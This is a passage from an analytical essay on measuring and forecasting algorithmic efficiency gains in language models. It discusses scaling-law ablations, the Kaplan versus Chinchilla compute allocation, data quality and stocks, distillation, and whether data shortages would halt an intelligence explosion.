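The scores can also overstate progress, because developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally better at other work. Dividing by the elasticity magnifies this error. With an elasticity of 0.454, tuning that inflated the time horizon by 10% a year would add about 23% a year to measured efficiency. Anson Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

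Better data and the growing advantage of newer designs at larger scale both contribute to the residual, so its makeup is a separate question.

Tadepalli combined four estimates into a rate of about 2.5x a year. He gave half the weight to the price estimate for science questions, which is closest to the quantity his model uses, and divided the rest equally among three estimates based on training. The weights are a matter of judgement, and weighting all four equally would give about 2.2x.

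Anson Ho's 80% interval of 2x to 50x a year comes from a review of the literature, where error bars run from about 1.1x to 300x. He is somewhat reassured that several approaches all point to rapid progress, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because MIRI, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and Whitfill and colleagues all rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates. His wide interval is therefore reasonable, but it allows very different forecasts. A developer with a hundredth of the compute used to train today's best model would need about 14 months to match it at 50x a year, and more than six and a half years at 2x.

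### Why a smooth trend can hide jumps

Ho and colleagues' equation multiplies efficiency by the same factor every year, so it produces a smooth curve from any history.

In a hypothetical series of ten yearly efficiency measurements, the first five are identical, then one discovery raises efficiency a thousandfold, and it stays at that level for the last five. The best straight line through the logarithms corresponds to growth by a factor of 2.8 a year, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, and accounts for 76% of the variation. A reader who saw only the slope and the quality of the fit could easily conclude that efficiency had roughly tripled every year, when it had risen only once.

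A jump that large would be obvious in clean data but can be hard to identify in these records, because they contain only a few comparable models a year and the models' efficiency differs for reasons unrelated to time. The fivefold gap in compute between Grok 4 and GPT-5, for example, could reflect a sudden advance at OpenAI, a wasteful training run at xAI or errors in the compute estimates. A good overall fit also does little to rule out jumps. Ho and colleagues' equation accurately predicts the losses of models left out of the fit, with an R² of about 0.91, but differences in model size and data can produce most of that accuracy even if efficiency improves in steps.

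Researchers can add a step or a change of slope to the equation by hand, as Ho and colleagues did for the Transformer. They also tested whether the rate of progress changed at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017 showed a pronounced difference, and they considered the evidence for a drastic speed-up weak. They say their method can't measure progress over short periods or the value of particular innovations, and they recommend experiments for that.

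*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for accelerations more systematically, using an algorithm to find the date when the trend in frontier capability changes. It finds an acceleration in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In simulated data, the procedure usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months, but it also found accelerations in 38% of simulations that contained none. Because the procedure tracks capability, even a real acceleration could come from either more compute or better methods. Separating the two requires the residual, which nobody can calculate until the new models are out and someone has estimated their compute.

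## Experiments that take algorithmic progress apart

Ho and colleagues used a regression to estimate that better methods had raised efficiency about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023, but it could not show which methods were responsible. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without individual innovations. The ones they tested together raised efficiency less than tenfold. Most of the rest seems to come from two changes whose benefit grows with compute, so some of the measured progress in methods depended on training runs getting larger.

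### Removing one component at a time

The first experiments used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and the components that had become standard by 2023. Gundlach and colleagues replaced one component at a time with an older version, retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and measured how much compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss that every version could reach.

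Most of the gains were below 2x. The largest of these, 1.87x, came from moving the normalisation step from after each block of calculations to before it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a manageable range. A newer optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments, gave 1.67x. Rotary embeddings gave 1.44x over the original Transformer's way of encoding word positions, and a newer activation function, the simple non-linear step in each layer, gave 1.17x. Schedules for lowering the learning rate during training differed by less than 5%.

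These gains overlap, so multiplying the separate estimates overstates the total. With the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer included, the product is 21.7x, but the modern Transformer was only 7.9x as efficient as the LSTM. For the changes made since the first Transformer, the product is 3.55x and the measured gain was 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

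It is uncertain how much the gains overlap. The 1.33x comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7x, much closer to the prediction. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added components to an older design instead of removing them from a new one, and found little overlap. Adding three components to a small model gave 3.48x, compared with the 3.65x expected if their separate gains multiplied perfectly.

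Some innovations are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research: about 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Even with these, the total at small scale is about 76x, and Ho and colleagues' figure is roughly 290 times as large.

### A gap that widens

The next experiments compared whole designs at different scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a dozen or more sizes each and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

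- Transformer: L − 1.9 = A·C^(−a), with a = 0.093
- LSTM: L − 1.9 = B·C^(−b), with b = 0.067

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove. A tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest by 19% for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute-equivalent gain of the Transformer over an LSTM trained with compute C:

f(C) = (B/A)^(1/a) · C^(1 − b/a)

If a and b were equal, C would drop out and the gain would be the same at every scale. With these exponents, f grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. The gain was 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and 29x at a more demanding loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77x. Sanderson and colleagues got 20x to 50x for the same switch from published results on machine translation.

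The gains from smaller changes varied much less with scale. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, and the gain from the newer optimiser was about the same at every scale tested.

The comparison may still be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time scaling LSTMs, so better settings might make the LSTM curve steeper. Similarly, people had long considered SGD, an older optimiser, clearly worse for Transformers until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues did tune both designs, and they found that a two-layer LSTM was worse than their one-layer version.

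### Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law that implies

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27

Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, in the work that introduced a model called Chinchilla, found that developers should increase model size and data at about the same rate. Their rule follows from the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β (where A and B are new constants, unrelated to those in the LSTM comparison). At the best split, moving a little compute from data to parameters raises one error by as much as it lowers the other:

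α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponents are 0.45 for model size and 0.55 for text. When compute grows tenfold, a developer following Chinchilla's rule makes the model 2.8 times larger and uses 3.5 times as much text. Under Kaplan's rule, the developer makes the model 5.4 times larger and uses 1.9 times as much text.

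To measure how much compute the mistake wasted, Gundlach and colleagues calculated the loss that Kaplan's rule would produce and then the compute that Chinchilla's rule would need to reach the same loss. Their formula gives an efficiency gain of about 1.0x at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.2x at 10²⁰, 3.4x at 10²² and 18x at 10²⁴. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a model built by Kaplan's rule would train on so little text that the error from limited data would be ten times the error from limited size.

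Later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in Kaplan's experiments. At that scale the two rules give similar results, so following the wrong one did little harm. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction took two years partly for this reason and partly because finding it required many expensive large training runs. Outsiders don't know which rule the developers of many historical models followed, so the calculated gain is what developers could have saved, not necessarily what they did save.

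### Adding the gains up to 2023

For a large model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain over the LSTM of

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360x

The 352x comes from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule, the 3.7x from moving to Chinchilla's rule, and the 2.6x from everything else, including 2x for mixture of experts. Because the gains multiply, each one's share of the total should be measured in logarithms. On that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) = 88% of the total, and the switch to Transformers alone for 72%.

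The total of 3,360x is much less certain than the share. The largest Transformer in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, so the estimate extrapolates across almost five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curves held to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total also differs between versions of the study. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for a 2026 conference gives 6,930x over the same period, with the two changes accounting for close to 90% of it.

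The current total falls 6.5x short of 22,000x. Better data, other innovations or error in the exponents could explain the gap. But the 22,000x target is doubtful because of the selection bias Whitfill identified in the records, so getting close to it is only weak confirmation.

### How bigger runs come to look like better methods

The residual equation from the historical records, gA = gY/ε − gC (with ε as the elasticity), shows how scale dependence affects a forecast. Take the removable loss as the measure of performance, and suppose a developer trains ever larger copies of the same Transformer without changing anything else. Performance then grows 0.093·gC. An analyst who uses the Transformer's own elasticity calculates

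gA = (0.093/0.093)·gC − gC = 0

With the LSTM's elasticity, the result is

gA = (0.093/0.067)·gC − gC ≈ 0.39·gC

If compute grows 4.1x a year, that growth alone produces an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year, with no new ideas. This roughly matches the 63% a year that Gundlach and colleagues find for a series of unchanging Transformers measured against an LSTM. The same series shows no growth when measured against a plain Transformer. Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. Forecasting how much better next year's methods will be than today's requires today's methods as the reference. The 63% rate doesn't measure that improvement, because its reference is a design that nobody uses any more.

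The distinction matters most when compute growth changes. Suppose measured efficiency grows 3x a year, with the scale effect and new ideas each contributing a factor of 1.7. If compute growth fell from 4.1x to 2x a year, the scale effect would shrink to 1.3x and efficiency growth to about 2.3x. Effective compute would then grow about 4.5x a year. A forecaster who treated efficiency as independent of compute would predict 6x.

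Economists have the same problem when economies of scale end up in the Solow residual. Forecasters can't extrapolate inputs and efficiency separately and multiply the results, because slower input growth also slows efficiency gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the size of this effect using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates. With compute rising as it did, efficiency improved 21,400x between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have improved 155x, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the Transformer.

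It is less clear how much of the published rates this explains. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that Ho and colleagues had many models from after 2018, at various dates and sizes. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should have found no progress, though the result would be noisy because compute rose so closely with time. Anson Ho, the regression's lead author, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that scale dependence probably explains an important part of those rates.

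The LSTM can't explain everything, though. Whitfill and colleagues got about 3.5x a year with an elasticity measured on recent Transformers, so their residual must come from something else, such as data, post-training or changes whose scale dependence these experiments didn't test. Anson Ho of Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explain this more easily.

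Scale dependence also means that the size of a sudden gain depends on when it arrives. By these estimates, the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, excluding mixture of experts, rose from 77x at 2017 compute levels to about 1,700x at 2023 levels. On a log scale, a little under 60% of the 2023 advantage was available as soon as the new design appeared, and the rest came gradually as training runs grew. If everyone had overlooked the Transformer until 2023, the jump would have been worth 6.8 years of progress at 3x a year, compared with 4.0 years in 2017.

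Forethought argues that such an oversight is unlikely to last, because even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin. This argument is plausible for a design that already works at small scale, but less reassuring for one that does poorly until training runs are very large.

### What cheap tests can miss

Suppose an innovation's efficiency gain is (C/10¹⁸)^0.2, where C is compute in FLOP. The innovation breaks even at 10¹⁸ FLOP and gives a 10x gain at 10²³. A researcher who tests it at 10¹⁶ FLOP will probably drop it, because the gain there is 0.4, so the new method needs 2.5 times as much compute as the old one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow the discovery of innovations as well as reduce their value.

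Sanderson and colleagues looked for this pattern in scaled-down versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They trained models of two sizes for the same number of steps and measured the gain from each algorithmic change. Three of the changes concern attention, the part of a Transformer that lets each token draw on others. Sparse attention restricts which tokens it can draw on, multi-query attention saves memory, and FlashAttention computes standard attention faster on a chip.

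| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

They classify the first three rows as compute-independent, because the changes help at both sizes, and the last two as compute-dependent, because the changes hurt the small model and roughly break even in the larger one. But the combined gain from the changes classified as compute-independent fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. If that trend continued, these changes would soon stop helping. The last two rows are also odd, because both changes gave the larger model a lower final loss than the unmodified version, which by the study's definition should produce a gain above 1.

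Two sizes so close together can't show how an innovation behaves in a training run a million times larger. Most of the study's evidence for compute dependence comes from published comparisons, some of them weak. For example, the upper estimate of 11x for mixture of experts comes from comparing the chip hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the two models were trained on different chips and data and differ in many other ways.

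In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an essay on the study he co-wrote, Josephson concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A reply disputes this. Researchers found the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in experiments of about 10¹⁹ FLOP or less. That is roughly an hour of computation on one modern chip, and about seven orders of magnitude less than the largest recent runs. An innovation can be discovered at small scale even if it is more valuable at large scale. The reply also objects that multi-query attention is meant to make finished models more efficient to run, so its effect on training is a poor measure of its value.

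The reply is right about discovery. In the example above, a second test at 10¹⁷ FLOP would give a gain of 0.63 instead of 0.4, and a researcher who plotted both points could predict the crossover at 10¹⁸. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from runs that used a thousandth of the compute or less. Such predictions work only if the trend holds, and it often doesn't. Anson Ho of Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Prediction is even harder for outside forecasters, because companies rarely publish such tests.

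### A few large changes or many small ones

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress consists of long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of design. Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, disagree and hold that efficiency has improved largely through many incremental changes that accumulate. They cite *The Efficiency Spectrum of Large Language Models* (Ding, Chen and Zhu, 2023), which surveys methods for making language models more efficient, from training data and network design to ways of running the finished model. A survey is good evidence that many such methods exist, but to show that they produced most of the gain, one would have to measure each method's contribution and how well the contributions combine.

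The overlap between small changes makes the incremental view harder to defend. The two scale-dependent changes together give a gain of about 1,300x. If small changes of 1.2x multiplied perfectly, it would take 39 of them to match that. If they overlapped as much as in Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, where 3.55x shrank to 1.33x, it would take about 175. With the overlap in their individual training runs, it would take about 50. Fifty useful changes in a decade is believable, so the incremental view depends heavily on how much small changes overlap, which nobody has measured well.

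There are certainly more innovations than anyone has tested. A reply to Byrnes counts more than 40, many of them in recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and estimates that one new optimiser alone gives a gain of about 2x. An author of the MIT study answered that the study covers only 2012 to mid-2023, which leaves out most of these. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that AI companies regularly find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and once in a while 10x. One 10x gain equals about a dozen 1.2x gains multiplied together, so even on his account the rare large gains could supply much of the total.

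The gains from other changes may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies that estimate the gain from mixture of experts at 7x and 20x for large runs, and growing with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2x. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a model design that grows deeper during training. A 7.4-billion-parameter version matched a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on reasoning and knowledge tests with about a twentieth of the compute, and the advantage increased with scale. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so some of the twentyfold difference may come from better data. The increase with scale is more useful to forecasters than the twentyfold figure, because it gives some warning of further gains in larger runs.

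Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Byrnes, who says he is no expert in training language models, sorts the changes into five groups:

| Group | Examples | His assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Network design, optimisers | Probably under 10x since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule |
| Longer inputs | Attention that needs less memory | Probably very important, size unknown |
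| Fit to hardware | FlashAttention, less precise arithmetic | Large at first, but with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation | Important, size unknown |
| New kinds of ability | Reasoning training, images | Hard to express as efficiency |

A gain of 10x since 2018 is only about 30% a year. Byrnes thinks higher estimates, such as Amodei's guess of 4x a year, probably count some progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the connections between them become so congested that it can use only 40% of their computing power, down from 60%. If its engineers get back to 60%, they might call that a 1.5x gain, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at full value would be counting the same improvement again. Such work isn't an efficiency gain if efficiency is defined by the number of operations.

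The last group is the most disputed. A reader objected that if reasoning training lets a small model match a much larger one, the saving in compute can be measured like any other. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI lists one such estimate, roughly 10x for early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. But none of the experiments here covered post-training, and Forethought knows of no study that measures how its gains change with compute. One reason to expect the gains to grow with compute is that rewarding correct answers works only if the model produces some, which a very small model may almost never do.

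Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a fall of about 600x in seven years. He suggests 6x came from cheaper hardware, 5x from the learning algorithm, 2.5x from a better fit to hardware and 8x from data, which multiply to 600x. He offers these as plausible guesses, and the total can't confirm the split between algorithm and data, since 8x from the algorithm and 5x from data would fit just as well.

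## Data as an input and as a source of efficiency

Better data could account for much of the efficiency gain that experiments on network design don't explain, but data are hard to classify. Additional training text is an input, like extra hours of work, whereas better-chosen text produces a better model from the same number of tokens, so the improvement is counted in the residual as an efficiency gain.

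Suppose q is the value of an average token relative to a token of base-year text. Effective data are then qD, so doubling q lowers the loss as much as doubling D. But training compute is 6ND, which does not depend on q, so a developer who doubles q can halve D and reach the same loss with half the compute. If quality works as a simple multiplier like this, raising it by some factor raises efficiency by the same factor.

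Economists have the same choice with labour. Jorgenson and Griliches weighted hours by schooling, which moves growth from productivity to labour input. They took their weights from relative pay, but most text has no price. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) adjust their estimate of the world's text for quality, but there is no standard measure of quality. They therefore call one dataset better than another if training on it gives better performance at a similar size. By that definition, nobody can know q before training a model. Schooling is also easier to forecast than q, since next year's method of choosing text may not exist yet.

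### Datasets compared under one recipe

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of better text on model performance by changing only the data and keeping the network design and training recipe fixed. They started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and tested the trained models on 53 tasks. Their main score averages results on 22 of these tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

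Models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens from one of four well-known public datasets, scored between 34.2 (C4) and 36.9 (RefinedWeb). RefinedWeb contains only filtered web pages, yet it outperformed the two datasets that also include sources such as Wikipedia.

Li and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to recognise good pages and kept the top 10%. The results depended heavily on the classifier's examples of good text. When these were a conventional mix of Wikipedia, books and web pages, the model trained on the selected pages scored 37.5. When they were sample answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, it scored 41.0. This 3.5-point difference is larger than the spread among the four public datasets. In the same study, doubling the amount of training text added about 3 to 5 points, so the better examples raised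 the score about as much as multiplying compute by roughly 1.7 to 2.1. That is similar to the 2x that Gundlach and colleagues assumed for mixture of experts.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of the finished dataset scored 50.8% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size scored 45.8% after training on 2 trillion tokens, which took about seven times as much compute. This comparison is less controlled, because Meta used its own recipe. To check whether the model had seen the answers, Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU questions, and the score didn't fall. They acknowledge that their models are weaker at code and mathematics.

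Small experiments were a good guide to larger ones. Across ten ways of choosing data, the scores of models with about 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those of 7-billion-parameter models, which take nearly 300 times as much compute to train. Developers can therefore find better data with less compute than they would need to find a network design that helps only at large scale.

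### Data against model design

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of calling everything other than compute "algorithmic". His best example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which by his account performs far better than Llama 2 despite a practically identical design and training setup. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages and probably knows more about obscure forum posts, but nobody measures that knowledge.

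Millidge says he offers no detailed evidence. Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of better data. He suggests settling the question by training both old and new model designs on both old and new data.

Patel and Han reported an experiment of this kind in a September 2026 post on Dwarkesh Patel's website. They chose published model recipes and public datasets to represent the state of the art from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 and OpenWebText to OLMo-2 and UltraFineWeb. They trained models from scratch on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

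At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data improved efficiency 12.0x (1.51x a year) and the newer recipe improved it 3.7x (1.24x a year). The gain from data almost certainly came from the choice of text and not its amount, because by Chinchilla's rule a run of this size needs only about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has about 9 billion.

Changing both the data and the recipe gave a gain of 1.57x a year, which compounds to about 15x over six years. If the separate gains from data (12.0x) and recipe (3.7x) multiplied, the total would be about 44x. On these figures, the new recipe adds a gain of only about 1.25x when the new data are already in use.

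That is hard to reconcile with Patel and Han's conclusion that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven datasets at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and found that adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variance in scores. But overlap barely changes this statistic. If the logarithm of efficiency rose evenly with each newer recipe and dataset, and the gains overlapped enough to reduce 44x to 15x, an additive equation would still explain about 97% of the variance. Each multiplier is an estimate, so noise could account for some of the gap between 44x and 15x, but the gains probably overlap more than the 88% suggests.

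The joint rate of 1.57x a year is far below the roughly 3x from records of past models. Patel and Han give several reasons:

- Some improvements pay off only in larger models or with longer inputs.
- Changes that make a finished model cheaper to run don't count, and every model used the same method of dividing text into tokens.
- Other recipes, datasets or tests would have given different numbers. The Pile, a dataset rich in code and scientific papers, did worse than OpenWebText on these tests of ordinary English.
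- Most of the datasets are selections from Common Crawl, so the experiment leaves out expert-written and artificial data.

It also leaves out post-training, the source of many recent gains.

The ratio of data gains to model gains may not hold for large models either. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity, so each poor page displaces something useful, while a large one can absorb mediocre text and still benefit from its variety. They also think new designs helped mainly by letting developers use far more compute without training becoming unstable or the chips running out of memory. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP does not measure that benefit.

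Li and colleagues found that data selection still helps at about 10²² FLOP, a thousand times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs. But Li and colleagues' dataset has only 3.8 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion, which would have taken about four passes through that dataset. A developer with a very large training run therefore has to accept some lower-quality text, repeat the good text or find more of it.

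Patel and Han's results are consistent with the experiments that attributed most of the gain to Transformers and Chinchilla's rule. Those experiments, and the historical estimate they were meant to explain, measured loss on a fixed body of text. Data chosen to teach mathematics may greatly improve a mathematics score without making a model much better at predicting ordinary web pages. Data will therefore usually seem more important when researchers measure efficiency with tests than with loss.

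### When a larger model supplies the data

Developers can also use one model to produce training material for another. This material can be synthetic data, which is text written by a model, such as worked solutions or rephrased web pages. In distillation, a smaller model is trained to match a larger model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train.

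On those figures, the efficiency gain is 1/0.03, or about 33x. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and counting both training runs brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute, so the gain disappears. If ten small models shared BERT's compute equally, each would account for 13% of it, including its own training, for a gain of 7.7x. Someone who already has access to the larger model saves 97%, but a forecast of the frontier should include the larger model's compute.

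The larger model also uses compute to write the data. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a model with 405 billion parameters writes text for one with 8 billion, writing each token takes (2 × 405)/(6 × 8) ≈ 17 times as much compute as training on it once. An analyst who counts only the small model's training run therefore misses most of the compute used, even if the total excludes the larger model's own training.

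*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that distillation is the main reason the price of a given level of performance has been falling about 3x a year. As the largest models improve, so do the small models that learn from them. If that is right, a forecaster who sees an unusually large training run can expect cheaper models of similar ability to follow. Growth in compute would then give some warning of efficiency gains, but only of gains in catching up to the largest models. Epoch AI points out that distillation can't fully explain rapid progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast rates.

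It is less clear how far synthetic data can improve frontier models. Such data has worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answers. Villalobos and colleagues found mixed evidence that it helps in other areas. Models trained repeatedly on the outputs of other models can produce increasingly uniform and unrealistic text, though mixing in human writing reduces the problem.

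### How much text is left

The supply of human writing seems like the easiest data series to extrapolate. Villalobos and colleagues estimated it from the size of Google's index, the average length of a web page and the number of internet users.

| Stock of text in 2024 | Trillion tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Web pages in search indexes | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
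| Whole web, including closed platforms and messages | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10% to 40% of indexed text is good enough to use after duplicates are removed. They also allow for repetition. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that several passes over the same text work nearly as well as new text, but that the benefit fades with further repetition. Their estimates of the most that repetition can achieve ranged from 3x to 15x as much effective data. Villalobos and colleagues cap it at 5x because reaching 15x would waste a great deal of compute.

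With both adjustments, the usable stock is about 300 trillion tokens (90% interval: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) estimated 60 to 160 trillion tokens of high-quality web text, apparently without counting repetition. Both figures depend on how good text must be to count as usable. Li and colleagues' strict filter kept only 1.6% of the tokens in their pool, partly because it also removed duplicates.

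Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. The date depends heavily on how fast training datasets grow. They used a rate of 2.4x a year, while Epoch AI gives 3.7x on its trend page. Starting from the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3 in 2024, a dataset would reach 300 trillion tokens in 3.4 years at 2.4x a year, or 2.3 years at 3.7x. Developers who train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run would reach that size sooner.

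The forecast of when developers will run out of text has already been revised once, because they learned to use data more efficiently. In November 2022, *Will we run out of ML data?* predicted that they would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, probably in 2024. Later findings showed that carefully filtered web pages were better than hand-picked sources, which raised the estimated stock of usable text about 5x, and that training on the same text more than once could raise it another 2x to 5x. Together, these changes multiplied the stock by 10 to 25, equal to 2.6 to 3.7 years of growth at 2.4x a year.

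### Paying people for data

Of all the kinds of data, human-made data bought to order has the price most like a wage. Developers pay doctors, programmers and other experts to write questions and demonstrate their reasoning. They also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces or websites where a model attempts a task and a program scores the result. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

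Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, at around $1 billion each in 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including training environments. If analysts counted this spending as an input, as Jorgenson and Griliches wanted to do with investment in knowledge, some of the AI residual would be reclassified as growth in inputs.

The record of spending on data is too short to forecast sudden efficiency gains. Millidge thinks this spending may be growing as fast as spending on compute, 3x to 4x a year, but says he doesn't have enough evidence to claim it. There is also no published measure of how much capability a dollar of expert data buys. Companies' data purchases do indicate which skills they are trying to improve, so a surge in orders for accounting tasks is a reasonable sign that models will soon get better at accounting.

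### Would a shortage stop rapid progress?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers an extreme case in which AI systems take over AI research and their improvements speed up further improvements. It argues that data shortages would slow this process but not stop it.

Forethought argues that faster research doesn't require ever more text, because efficiency gains by definition achieve the same capability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same dataset in every experiment. This argument is sound but limited. Forethought accepts that reliance on scale-dependent innovations could prevent progress from accelerating, but classes this as a compute problem.

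Improving data quality is harder, because filtering web pages and paying experts both rely on skill that people already have. Once models are better than the best experts, they would have to produce superior examples themselves, by reasoning for a long time or by attempting hard problems with checkable answers. New methods create a related difficulty. Today's models can work with the Transformer partly because people have written millions of pages about it. An AI system that invented a replacement would have no such text to learn from, and generating it would take compute.

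Forethought treats each of these as slowing progress by about the same proportion at every stage. If successive advances would have taken 10, 8 and 6.4 months, a 50% delay makes them take 15, 12 and 9.6 months, so each still takes a fifth less time than the one before. Forethought thinks data problems are unlikely to more than double the total time.

The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If the handicap grew by 25% with each advance, because good examples became harder to make as models improved, the steps would stop getting shorter (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Forethought supports the conclusion by pointing out that training data have already come close to the level of top experts in many fields, perhaps without any slowdown. That is some evidence that the handicap is small, but not of how fast it would grow beyond that level. Forethought is also optimistic only about the period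 after AI systems match human researchers. It thinks a lack of data on skills such as research judgement could cause a significant delay before then.

Forethought says that a shortage of high-quality internet text reduced the gains from larger pre-training runs in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, maintained the overall pace of progress. A forecaster who predicted the shortage and therefore expected capability to stall would have been wrong about the stall.

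### Which data gave warning

A forecaster in late 2022 could have seen that training datasets were growing quickly and that high-quality text might soon run out. The forecaster could not have inferred from these facts that better filtering and repeated training on the same text would multiply the usable stock 10 to 25 times. The approaching shortage was a reason to expect more research on data, but it gave no basis for predicting which methods would work, or when.

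Even specialists in these trends underestimated data selection. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that it didn't look very promising because its gains tended to be modest. In one study they cited, careful selection helped about as much as 20% more data. Li and colleagues published their much larger gains the same month. Villalobos and colleagues were partly discussing different techniques, and their overall forecast allowed for improvements in data efficiency. But they could not have discovered their mistake from the number of tokens or the size of the web.

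Company accounts wouldn't have given much warning either, because the improvement cost so little. Li and colleagues' best filter was a simple classifier trained on about 400,000 documents, and it did better than more elaborate methods, including one that used a language model to judge each page.

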